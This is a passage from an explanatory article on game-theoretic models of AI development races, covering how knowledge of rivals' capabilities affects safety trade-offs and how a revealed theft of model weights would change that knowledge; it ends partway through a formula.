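# Does Knowing a Rival's Capabilities Make an AI Race More Dangerous? Formal Models and the Case of a Revealed Theft

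## What a race model is, and what a stolen AI model would change

An AI race is a competition between rival developers, companies or states, to be the first to build an advanced form of artificial intelligence. The EA Forum's reference entry classes it as a technology race, a contest in which whoever arrives first takes all or most of the benefits. Economists have modelled such contests since around 1980, beginning with firms racing for a patent, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of AI competition, still builds on that work. The loser of a patent race has wasted its research budget. An AI race adds the hazard that a developer hurrying to win may release a system that causes a catastrophe, which would harm the losers as well as the winner.

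A race model describes a competition mathematically. The modeller specifies who competes, what each competitor can choose, what each one knows and how much each one values every possible result, then works out which sets of choices leave no competitor expecting to gain by changing only its own. For AI, the most important choice is how much safety to give up for speed. Whether developers give up more safety once they know how capable their rivals are depends on the model.

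### Safety against speed

Most AI race models assume a safety-performance trade-off, meaning that more precaution slows progress. During a month of testing before a release, a rival may release first, and chips assigned to safety research can't be used to train the next AI model. Some safety work is an exception, since making an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. Race models concern the precautions that do slow progress.

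*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition weakens those precautions. One company shortens its safety testing to release sooner, and its competitors shorten theirs to keep up. All the companies end up investing less in safety than they would have preferred, while their relative positions stay much the same.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers in a contest between the United States and China: that the rival overtakes, that the contest sets off a war, and that people lose control of systems far more intelligent than themselves. Being overtaken hurts one side, but loss of control hurts both, however far behind one of them was, so modellers give every competitor the same lowest payoff if a disaster occurs. This assumption fits a runaway superintelligence better than a smaller accident, which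 might ruin the company responsible and leave its competitors better off.

### The quantities, and an example

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model in 2016. Each developer has a capability, x, which is how fast it would progress if it took no precautions. Each picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its performance is x − s, the best performer wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Suppose one developer has x = 1.4 and s = 0.9, so its performance is 0.5. A less capable rival with x = 0.8 and s = 0.2 has a performance of 0.6 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 10% if the more capable developer had won.

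Each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, which represents the importance of capability. Taking full precautions is equivalent to losing 1 unit of capability, so μ determines whether skill or corner-cutting counts for more. The lead, Δ, is the difference in capability between the leader and the next developer. With μ = 0.5, no lead can exceed 0.5, so any follower can overtake a fully cautious leader by dropping its own precautions. With μ = 10, the average lead between two developers is more than 3, and a follower that drops every precaution usually still loses.

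Enmity, e, measures how much worse a developer considers a rival's safe victory than its own. A developer scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. It therefore doesn't mind who wins safely when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Later models add decisiveness, m, which measures how strongly performance determines the winner. The winner is random when m = 0, and the best performer always wins when m is infinite.

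The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Take two developers of equal capability, each of which can take full precautions (s = 1) or trim them (s = 0.8, which means a 20% chance of disaster if it wins). If they choose alike, a coin toss decides the race; otherwise the one that trimmed wins. Averaging over the coin toss and the chance of disaster gives these scores:

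| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own score at e = 1 | Own score at e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed | Full | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Full | Trimmed | 0 | 0.64 |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 0.40 | 0.72 |

At e = 1, each developer scores higher by trimming, whatever its rival does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to trim, and each scores 0.40 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both took care. At e = 0.2, mutual care is an equilibrium, because a developer that trimmed alone would drop from 0.90 to 0.80. Mutual trimming is also an equilibrium, though a worse one. Which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

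### Who knows what

Developers' expectations depend on what they know, so a modeller has to state who knows which capabilities. There are three standard cases. Under no information, no developer knows any capability, including its own, as might be true at the start of a new line of research. Under private information, each developer knows only its own capability, and under public information, each knows everyone's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the risk of disaster is lowest under no information, which is why the EA Forum entry discusses AI races as a possible information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

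In these models, information is public when every developer has it, knows that the others have it, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. Theorists call this common knowledge. Suppose two laboratories have each learned through a leak that they are about level, but each believes that the other still thinks itself well ahead. Each expects its rival to feel it has time for testing, and plans accordingly. If a newspaper then reports that they are level, neither laboratory learns anything new about capabilities, but each now expects its rival to react to a close race, and may hurry for that reason alone.

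Real developers fall between the regimes because they can study a rival's released models but mostly cannot see what is still in the laboratory. The monitoring lag, L, is the time between a developer making progress internally and its rival learning of it. This lag matters most for pacing, which means developing no faster than safety work allows in the expectation that rivals do the same.

### What a thief takes, and what stays behind

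A theft can change both the competitors' capabilities and what people know about them. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lawfully tests models in the way a thief would test a stolen copy. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the Chinese model's published weights, ran them on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service, and reproduced the developer's scores on two tests. The mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and a thief with only the weights might have to work out such details for itself.

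A stolen copy also lacks some of the original's safeguards, because companies run them as separate software that is not included in the weights. Companies also train models to refuse certain requests, but CAISI warns that whoever hosts a model can remove the refusals.

The thief gets a copy of one model as it stood on one date, but not the chips that trained it, the staff who built it, or the successor they have begun. The victim keeps its own copy, so the theft advances the thief without setting the victim back. Serving a large model to many users, or running it as many agents at once, takes a lot of computing power, so a thief short of chips will get less out of the copy than the owner gets out of the original.

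Still, a stolen model may help the thief build the next one. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so a copy could speed up the thief's research as well as improve its position. They also cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. That would be true if thefts continued, but after a single theft the copy becomes outdated, and how soon the thief falls behind again depends on its own resources.

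### Silence, a report or an announcement

A company that discovers the theft can say nothing, tell its government in confidence, or announce it publicly. The thief knows that it has the copy, but until the company acts, the thief does not know whether anyone noticed.

| Response | The company's government | Other developers and the public | The thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Goes on believing in the old lead | Go on believing in the old lead | Cannot tell whether the company noticed |
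| Confidential report | Learns of the theft and can revise its estimate of the gap | Go on believing in the old lead, barring a leak or an official warning | Still cannot tell, though a sudden tightening of security may be a clue |
| Public announcement | Learns of the theft, and knows that everyone has | Learn of the theft, and know that everyone has | Learns that the company knows, and that everyone else does |

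Silence and a confidential report fit none of the three regimes, because they leave some parties knowing things that others don't. An announcement comes closest to public information, but the accused state may deny the theft, and outsiders may not know whether it has the chips to use the copy. If the company had not yet released the model, the announcement also reveals that the model exists.

Current rules leave much of this choice to companies. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, a theft of model weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.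 Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, in some cases within two days, as the law firm BCLP explains.

### The lead a theft could erase

How much a theft could change depends on the size of the lead. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It estimated that DeepSeek V4, also Chinese, lagged by about eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a single capabilities index, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months.

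Other measures suggest hardly any gap. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. According to Fortune (2026), the report put the American lead at just 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on Arena's front-end coding tests, and Axios reported this under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

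A week after Kimi K3 came out, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It did not achieve the most serious result on any of 41 tasks that tested writing software exploits, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

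The measures probably disagree because users' votes stop showing differences between models once most of them answer everyday questions well, while hard tasks still do. Hard tasks are the better guide for a race to the most advanced system, and a lag of six to nine months is a fair estimate for 2026, though it covers only released models. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, so the lead that governments and companies believe in can differ from the real one even before any theft.

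### The kinds of evidence

In static models, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, each developer chooses once. The mathematics shows exactly which assumptions produce which result, but not whether real companies fit those assumptions. Each developer's strength is a single number, so a theft can only be represented as a jump in the thief's capability, and there is no way to separate having a good AI model from being quick to build the next one. Dynamic models, in which developers watch one another and respond over time, can include that distinction and can be used to test whether pacing would last, but they require more assumptions.

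Experimenters put people or language models into a simplified race and record what they choose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more inclined to pick the unsafe option. Such experiments can test whether people behave as a model predicts, but the stakes are tiny compared with those of a real laboratory. The stakes were real in historical cases where governments discovered that a rival was closer, or further behind, than they had thought, and the records show what they did next. But these cases are few, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the discovery. An analyst can also apply the models to a single event, such as a revealed theft, to estimate the direction and rough size of the change in risk, though the estimates are only as good as the numbers put into the models.

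## The first model: why more knowledge raised the risk

The claim that rivals are safer when they know less about one another comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page report published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked what makes a race to build the first powerful AI more or less dangerous. They found, as they had expected, that hostility raises the risk and that extra competitors usually do. They were surprised to find that more knowledge about rivals also raises it.

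Shulman and Armstrong (2011) sketched an earlier version of the model, in which the risk of catastrophe depended on the number of competitors, how much speed each could gain by taking a given risk, how strongly each wanted to be first, and random noise in how long development took. The 2013 version leaves out the noise, and much of the later criticism is about that omission.

Shulman and Armstrong also explained why there might be only one prize. If advanced AI speeds up AI research, a country a few months behind could fall many generations of technology behind before its own research takes off. If progress were slower, a follower could still make money from a slightly older system or defend itself with one, so a single-prize model would exaggerate the pressure to be first.

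### The rules

Each of n developers is equally likely to have any capability x between 0 and μ, and all of them choose a safety level s once, simultaneously. As before, the developer with the highest x − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A developer scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Precautions therefore slow a developer down but raise its expected score if it wins, which is why any developer takes them.

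Full precautions remove all risk in this model. In *A model of AI development*, an online discussion of the report, one reader objected that the true risk would not be zero and might still be too high to accept.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. They treat this as true by definition, since a careless developer whose system went wrong first would have been the first to build one, and so would have won. But a runner-up could finish a month later, with fewer precautions, and cause a disaster then. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, and found that the more they do, the more dangerous the race becomes.

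### When nobody knows any capability

With no information, every developer is in the same position and chooses the same s. To find s, suppose one developer lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

Trimming safety by ε helps a developer if a rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of that is ε/μ, which is smaller when capabilities are spread over a wider range. A rival's win is worth (1 − e)s to the developer and its own win is worth s, so overtaking the rival gains it es. The expected benefit is therefore ε × es/μ.

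Trimming safety by ε hurts a developer if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. It then wins with ε more risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The benefit equals this loss at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the developer chooses full safety. With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 1.6, each chooses s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues defended the odd-sounding idea that an organisation might not know its own capability. They argued that organisations at the time had a fair notion of their own resources and knowledge but did not know how hard AI would be or which approach would work, so they could not tell how fast those resources would get them there. Emery-Xu and colleagues call not knowing one's own capability a lower bound on what states know, because in practice a state has at least some understanding of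 how to build the technology it wants.

The footnote fits 2026 less well than it did 2013. The leading companies have now built several generations of models and can compare them with the models others have released. They don't know how far their methods will take them, but they do know a good deal, so private information is the more realistic starting point for judging what happens when they learn about one another.

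### When each knows only its own

A developer that knows its own capability x can choose its safety level s accordingly. In equilibrium, each extra unit of capability raises safety by less than one unit, so the most capable developer always wins. A developer with capability x beats any one rival with probability x/μ and all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Trimming by ε again gains es for each rival overtaken. Now, however, the rivals' scores lie closer together than their capabilities do, because the stronger ones spend more on safety. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the scores are closer by a factor of 1 − s′, and a given trim overtakes proportionately more rivals. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and cancelling what the two sides share leaves

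es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x

If safety is a fixed multiple of capability, s = kx, then s′ = k and the equation gives k = 1/(en − e + 1). The equilibrium is therefore s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

For two developers at e = 1, this means s = x/2. A developer with x = 1.4 chooses s = 0.7, and its rival with x = 1.0 chooses s = 0.5. The stronger one wins, with x − s of 0.7 against 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 30%. Weak developers take more risk because extra danger hurts them only if they win, which they seldom do, while cutting safety gives them some chance of overtaking.

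### When everyone knows the gap

Now suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by Δ. A follower can match the leader's score only by taking Δ less precaution, so if the leader's safety is s, the follower's must be s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the follower, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

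The two developers from the last example, at 1.4 and 1.0, have a gap of 0.4. At e = 1 the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%, twice what it was when each knew only its own capability. If they had been at 1.9 and 0.3, public knowledge would have removed the risk, because the leader would have known it could take full precautions and stay ahead. If each had known only its own capability, the leader would have taken slightly less than full precautions in case the rival was stronger, leaving a 5% risk.

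Under this rule, only the gap between the developers' capabilities matters. Two developers at 9.5 and 9.4 behave exactly as they would at 0.5 and 0.4. If their capabilities are equal, the rule gives s = 0, so neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

The follower loses the race, but the leader has to cut its precautions because the follower is close behind. When e = 1 and the gap is below 1, the follower takes no precautions. At lower enmity, the outcome depends partly on what each expects of the other. With e = 0.5 and a gap of Δ = 0.4, Armstrong and colleagues' rule gives the leader a safety of 0.8, but if the leader expects the follower to drop every precaution, it has to go down to 0.4 to stay ahead. The follower gains nothing by becoming more careful because it loses either way. Every value of the leader's safety between 0.4 and 0.8 is an equilibrium, and the rule picks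 the safest.

In the 2013 discussion, one reader compared AI races to bank runs, in which customers either leave their money in place or all rush to withdraw it, depending on what they expect each other to do. The reader wondered whether any realistic race model would behave that way. This model does to some degree when information is public and enmity is below 1.

### The cliff at the finish line

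The public-information result depends heavily on the rule that the developer with the highest score always wins. If two developers have equal scores, even the smallest cut in safety raises a developer's chance of winning from a half to one. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, calls this jump a cliff and blames it for the race to the bottom.

The post replaces the cliff with a slope, so trimming safety makes winning somewhat more likely. A developer should then trim only if the percentage fall in its safety, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of value it expects to lose if the rival wins. Take two level developers, each with s = 0.8 and e = 0.5. Each would lose half the value if the other won, so giving up 1% of its safety is worthwhile only if its chance of winning rises by more than 2%, from 50%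 to about 51%. Any trim passes that test with the cliff, but many fail it on a gentle slope.

This also helps explain why ignorance looked so safe. A developer that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities can't tell whether a small cut to safety would put it ahead, so its chance of winning rises gradually as it cuts more, much as it would if luck played a part. Learning the exact gap brings back the cliff, the point where a small cut turns losing into winning. A reader of the post found this explanation more satisfying than the 2013 report's, and argued that real races mostly have no cliff, since nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture much of the value. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model and found that public information is more dangerous than private only when a small lead is very likely to win.

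Bostrom may have meant capability to include luck all along. *Superintelligence 28 collaboration*, a set of reading-group notes from 2015, points out that his book *Superintelligence* describes capability as raw ability and luck together. But if x includes luck, nobody can know x until the race is over, so the public case could never fully occur.

### The risk on average

Each safety rule applies to particular capabilities. To compare the regimes, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the winner's risk over every possible combination.

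| Who knows what | Safety (at most 1) | Risk when μ is low | Risk when μ is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Private | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Public | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

For two developers with e = 1 and μ = 4, for example, the public risk is 1 − 4/3 + 27/48, or 23%. The formulas give these figures for other cases:

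| Developers (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | None | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The no-information case is never the most dangerous, whatever the parameter values. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on the parameters. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that danger increases as developers know more about each other's capabilities and their own, which is a stronger claim than their results support. At e = 1 the private and public formulas are identical until μ passes 1, and at e = 0.5 with two developers, public information is safer than private until μ reaches about 1.7.

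When skill matters a great deal, though, public knowledge is clearly worse. At e = 1 and μ = 4, a developer with private information takes risks only if its own capability is below 2. Since the stronger developer wins, the winner has taken risks only if both are below 2, which happens in a quarter of races. The average risk in those races is a third, so the overall risk is 8%. With public information, the winner takes risks if the two are within 1 of each other. That happens in 44% of races, with an average risk of about 52%, so the overall risk is 23%.

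The same reasoning explains how fast each risk falls as μ grows. The chance that one developer has capability below a fixed level is proportional to 1/μ, so the chance that this is true of all n is proportional to 1/μⁿ. The chance that the top two are within a fixed distance of each other is proportional to 1/μ, so the public risk falls more slowly. At μ = 10, with two developers and e = 1, the private risk is 1.3% and the public risk is 9.7%.

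Lower enmity reduces risk much more when information is public. The public risk depends only on the number of developers and the ratio of μ to e, so halving e lowers it as much as doubling μ, and it disappears as e approaches 0. With private information, the risk for two developers at μ = 1 instead approaches a third, even when they hardly mind who wins. In that equilibrium each developer uses nearly all its capability for safety, so their scores are almost equal, and a little more precaution would put a developer behind many of the rivals it might be facing.

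### More developers

Adding developers always raises the risk when information is absent or public. With public information, the risk rises because the average gap between the top two developers is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows. At μ = 8 and e = 1, going from two developers to five raises the risk under public information from 12% to 27%.

Private risk instead falls at high μ, from 2.1% with two developers to 1.6% with five in the same example. Each weak developer takes more risk when there are more competitors, but a weak developer is less likely to win. With maximum enmity, five developers are safer than two once μ exceeds about 7.3. With e = 0.5, the threshold is about 3.8.

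Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge. They thought splitting groups up would help only in very specific situations and require the separated teams to forget each other's capabilities. Later work supports their view, at least on the number of competitors. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed in 2026 that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

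### One choice, with fixed capabilities

The developers in this model choose their safety levels once and simultaneously. Armstrong and colleagues justified going straight to the equilibrium by describing a process in which each developer lowers its safety a little, the others respond by lowering theirs, and this continues until nobody gains from another cut. But the mathematics doesn't include these steps, so no developer can watch a rival, match its restraint or retaliate when it speeds up.

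In 2013, one reader suggested that with several rounds, each choice could reveal what a developer believed about capabilities and risks, though the model might become too hard to solve. A reply to the 2018 post proposed hundreds of rounds in which developers earn money and power in proportion to what they invest in capability. The pressure to cut corners would then come from wanting a slightly better product this year, and a company might feel it even without a finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models developers who can respond to what they discover about each other, and whether their restraint can last may depend on the monitoring lag.

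Capability is fixed too. In the model, a developer that learns it is behind can take fewer precautions, but it can't hire more people, buy more chips or copy the leader's methods. In practice, a company that discovers a gap will probably try those first, and if it succeeds, the gap narrows. The model also leaves out the possibility that a developer might give up on the race and sell something else if it finds itself hopelessly behind.

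Developers in the model also know the risks they run. A participant in the 2013 discussion doubted that a real company would know its risks, and imagined one that had its researchers work without safeguards while reassuring them that a separate team was managing the risk. If developers overrate their own safety, their choices could be riskier than the equilibrium in every regime. Another participant thought the model was biased towards danger, because skimping on safety can ruin a company's reputation as well as save it money. Someone else replied that a ruthless company can manage its reputation dishonestly.

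### How bad a disaster is

At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find this too restrictive for superintelligence, where the disaster might be human extinction. In their model, two states each choose between pausing, which carries no risk of disaster, and racing, which carries a 15% risk, and the cost of a disaster can far exceed the benefit of winning. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are level. But as the cost of disaster rises, a mutual pause becomes stable, and eventually each state prefers to pause whatever the other does.

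The 2013 model can also represent very bad disasters, through a lower value of e. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to a safe rival 0, and a disaster −9. Adding 9 to each and dividing by 10 puts them on the model's scale, at 1, 0.9 and 0, so e = 0.1. With two developers and μ = 1, the public risk then falls from 67% to 10%, but the private risk falls only to 39%. Private information is safer only when μ is above about 4, where both risks are below 3%.

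The case against letting rivals learn about one another's capabilities is therefore strongest when each considers the other's victory almost as bad as a catastrophe. Leaders who talk about AI as a struggle for national survival may hold something close to that view, but those who believe a disaster could kill everyone, and act on that belief, should consider a rival's victory far less bad than a catastrophe.

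### Secrecy as advice

Armstrong and colleagues called their finding an information hazard, but they suggested encouraging developers to share more where μ and enmity are both low, and to keep their knowledge private where either is high. They also doubted that outsiders could do much to control what developers know, and warned in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

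EA Forum's *AI race* describes a further hazard of publicising the model. Developers who hear that ignorance is safer might adopt a culture of secrecy, and so find it harder to trust one another. Something like this began in the 2013 discussion, where a commenter was pleased to have the report to point to whenever people complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, was too secretive. The model doesn't support that use. In the model, the safer regime is one in which developers don't know even their own capabilities, and keeping secrets from others doesn't bring that about. When the model appeared in the journal *AI and Society*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added a condition to the abstract, saying that the results could guide policy "should these results persist in more realistic models".

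### Knowing the gap can help developers make a deal

Under the rule s = Δ/e, making a loss less painful should also reduce risk. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the rule to study a proposal that AI companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit they make. Losing the race would then hurt a company less, because part of the winner's profit would go to causes the loser also cares about. In the model, the promise has the same effect as lowering enmity.

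How much the pledge reduces enmity depends on the share of the profit pledged, τ, and on how companies feel about the donations. Bova and colleagues measure that feeling on the same scale as enmity, so a donation enmity, d, of 0.4 means that giving the prize away is 40% as bad as a disaster. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose two companies with e = 0.5 both know that the gap between them is 0.25. Without a pledge, the leader's safety is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and it expects a score of 0.5. If both promise to donate 62.5% of the prize, with d = 0.4, enmity falls to 0.25 and the leader can take full precautions, which cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. The leader gives up some profit, but avoiding disaster is worth more to it, so its score rises to 0.75. The follower's score rises from 0.25 to about 0.56.

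Bova and colleagues then asked whether companies would rather sign before or after learning each other's capabilities. If two companies with e = 0.5 and μ = 2 don't know each other's capabilities, a pledge of the whole prize is worthwhile only when donation enmity is about 0.4 or less. If the gap is public but too small for full safety, the leader always accepts some pledge when donation enmity is 0.5 or less, and this limit rises towards 1 as the gap shrinks. Public knowledge makes a close race more dangerous, but it also lets the leader see how much it would gain from a deal. At high enmity, however, companies are often more willing to sign before they know each other's capabilities.

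The calculation assumes that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the winner keeps its word. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that wealthy might be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce the pledge.

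## Adding luck: when knowledge of rivals makes the race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced the 2013 model's rule that the best performer always wins with one that leaves room for luck. Their finding that luck makes a race safer holds up well. They also found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to win. That result depends on an error in their formula for private information, and it disappears in their main example when the error is corrected.

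Their article, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is about two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI or a new biological weapon. Capability, safety and enmity work as they do in the 2013 model, and only the rule for picking the winner is new.

### How luck enters

A less capable team sometimes makes a discovery first. In a summary of their work for the EA Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the example of graphite, which slows neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi was the first to use it, but Soviet physicists, who were behind, had already made the same discovery and failed to apply it.

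In the model, a state whose performance is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m is decisiveness and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the two performances matters. Full precautions cost 1 unit of performance, so a lead of 0.1 is what one of two level states gains by giving up a tenth of full precautions.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.5 |
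|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 73% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% |
| 10 | 73% | 99% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is the 2013 rule.

### A tie that everyone knows about

Under the 2013 rule, disaster is certain when two developers are equally capable and both know it. Once luck is added, the probability of disaster depends on m and e.

Suppose both states choose safety s, and one considers trimming it by a tiny amount, ε. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and at that point the trim raises the state's chance by mε/4. As before, winning is worth es more to it than letting the rival win, so the expected gain is es × mε/4. The state would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now carries ε more risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/2. The two are equal at

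s = 2/(me)

and if that number is above 1, both states take full precautions.

At e = 0.8, the formula gives s = 2.5/m, so the risk of disaster is zero up to m = 2.5, 50% at m = 5, and 75% at m = 10. More generally, a known tie is safe when enmity is at most 2/m. At m = 10, states start cutting precautions once e passes 0.2, while at m = 2 they never do, even if each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

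Emery-Xu and colleagues say in their summary that even moderate uncertainty about the path of development is enough to stop evenly matched rivals from racing to the bottom. They note that leading AI companies regularly published their capability results and still invested in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. Luck may explain this, but the companies may also have minded each other's success less than the model assumes, or found that some safety work helps sell the product. The "moderate" uncertainty also has to involve quite a lot of luck. At e = 0.8, the risk in a known tie stays below 10% only if m is less than about 2.8, which means that a state giving up half of its precautions would raise its chance of winning from 50% to no more than about 80%.

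### Two opposite effects

When capabilities become public, two states may learn that they are close and both cut safety, or that they are far apart and compete less. Whether public knowledge makes the race safer on average depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, as in the article's main example, and m = 4. If the states learn that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety of 0.56, and the chance of disaster is 44%. If they learn that one is ahead by 1, the leader takes full precautions and the chance of disaster is 10%. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk under public information is 31%.

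Emery-Xu and colleagues write that public knowledge prevents weak laggards from cutting corners. Under their equations, the leader in this example becomes more careful instead. The state that knows it is 1 behind chooses a safety of 0.40, lower than in a tie, because extra danger hurts it only if it wins. Its lower safety does less damage because it wins only 17% of the time.

They illustrate the calming effect of a known gap with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, noting that Argentina and Brazil are technically able to build nuclear weapons but have not risked a race. States in the model, however, can't choose to stay out. If the model had an exit option, which they suggest as future work, laggards might show the restraint that the article attributes to them.

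Luck also removes the range of equilibria that the 2013 model allowed when information was public and enmity was below 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that for any finite m, each gap has exactly one equilibrium. As m grows, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, the value that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman picked.

### Risk mostly rises with decisiveness

When states know nothing or know only their own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with m, unless it is zero. Cutting safety is worth less when it does little to improve the chance of winning. The no-information case shows this most clearly. Its equilibrium is

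s = μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)])

again capped at 1. Here F(c) is the chance that a capability drawn at random, after adding a random amount for luck, comes out below c. With no luck, F(μ) − F(0) is 1, which gives the 2013 answer, μ/(2e). Luck spreads the results beyond the range from 0 to μ, so the difference shrinks and safety rises. At μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the risk is 20% when m is infinite, 7% at m = 7 and zero at m = 4.

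With public information, risk does not always rise with m. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that it is higher when m is very large than when m is close to zero, and in their simulations it dips slightly as m rises beyond about 20. The developers at 1.4 and 1.0 from the 2013 model show why. At e = 1, their risk is 52% at m = 5, 65% at m = 10 and 60% when m is infinite. At m = 10, the follower still wins about a quarter of the time, with a safety of 0.13. When m is infinite, it never wins, so its low safety no longer adds to the risk.

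### Does the order between public and private flip?

In the model, having no information is never riskier than having private information, but the ranking of public information varies. According to the article, at μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. If m is infinite, however, the two are equally risky, at 49%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the change by how much a state gains from cutting safety. If its current chance of winning is P, giving up safety raises that chance at a rate of m × P(1 − P) per unit. In a race that everyone knows is close, P is near a half, so the rate is about m/4. As m falls from 20 to 10, the rate drops from 5 to 2.5, and both states quickly restore their precautions. Under private information, the typical rival is some way ahead or behind. With a performance gap of 0.23, about average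 in the 2013 equilibrium at these values, the same fall in m raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.8, because a lagging state now has some chance of overtaking. Precautions therefore recover more slowly.

That argument covers a rival at an average distance, but a state with private information also has to allow for rivals that are nearly level. The article's formula is meant to include them all:

s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ

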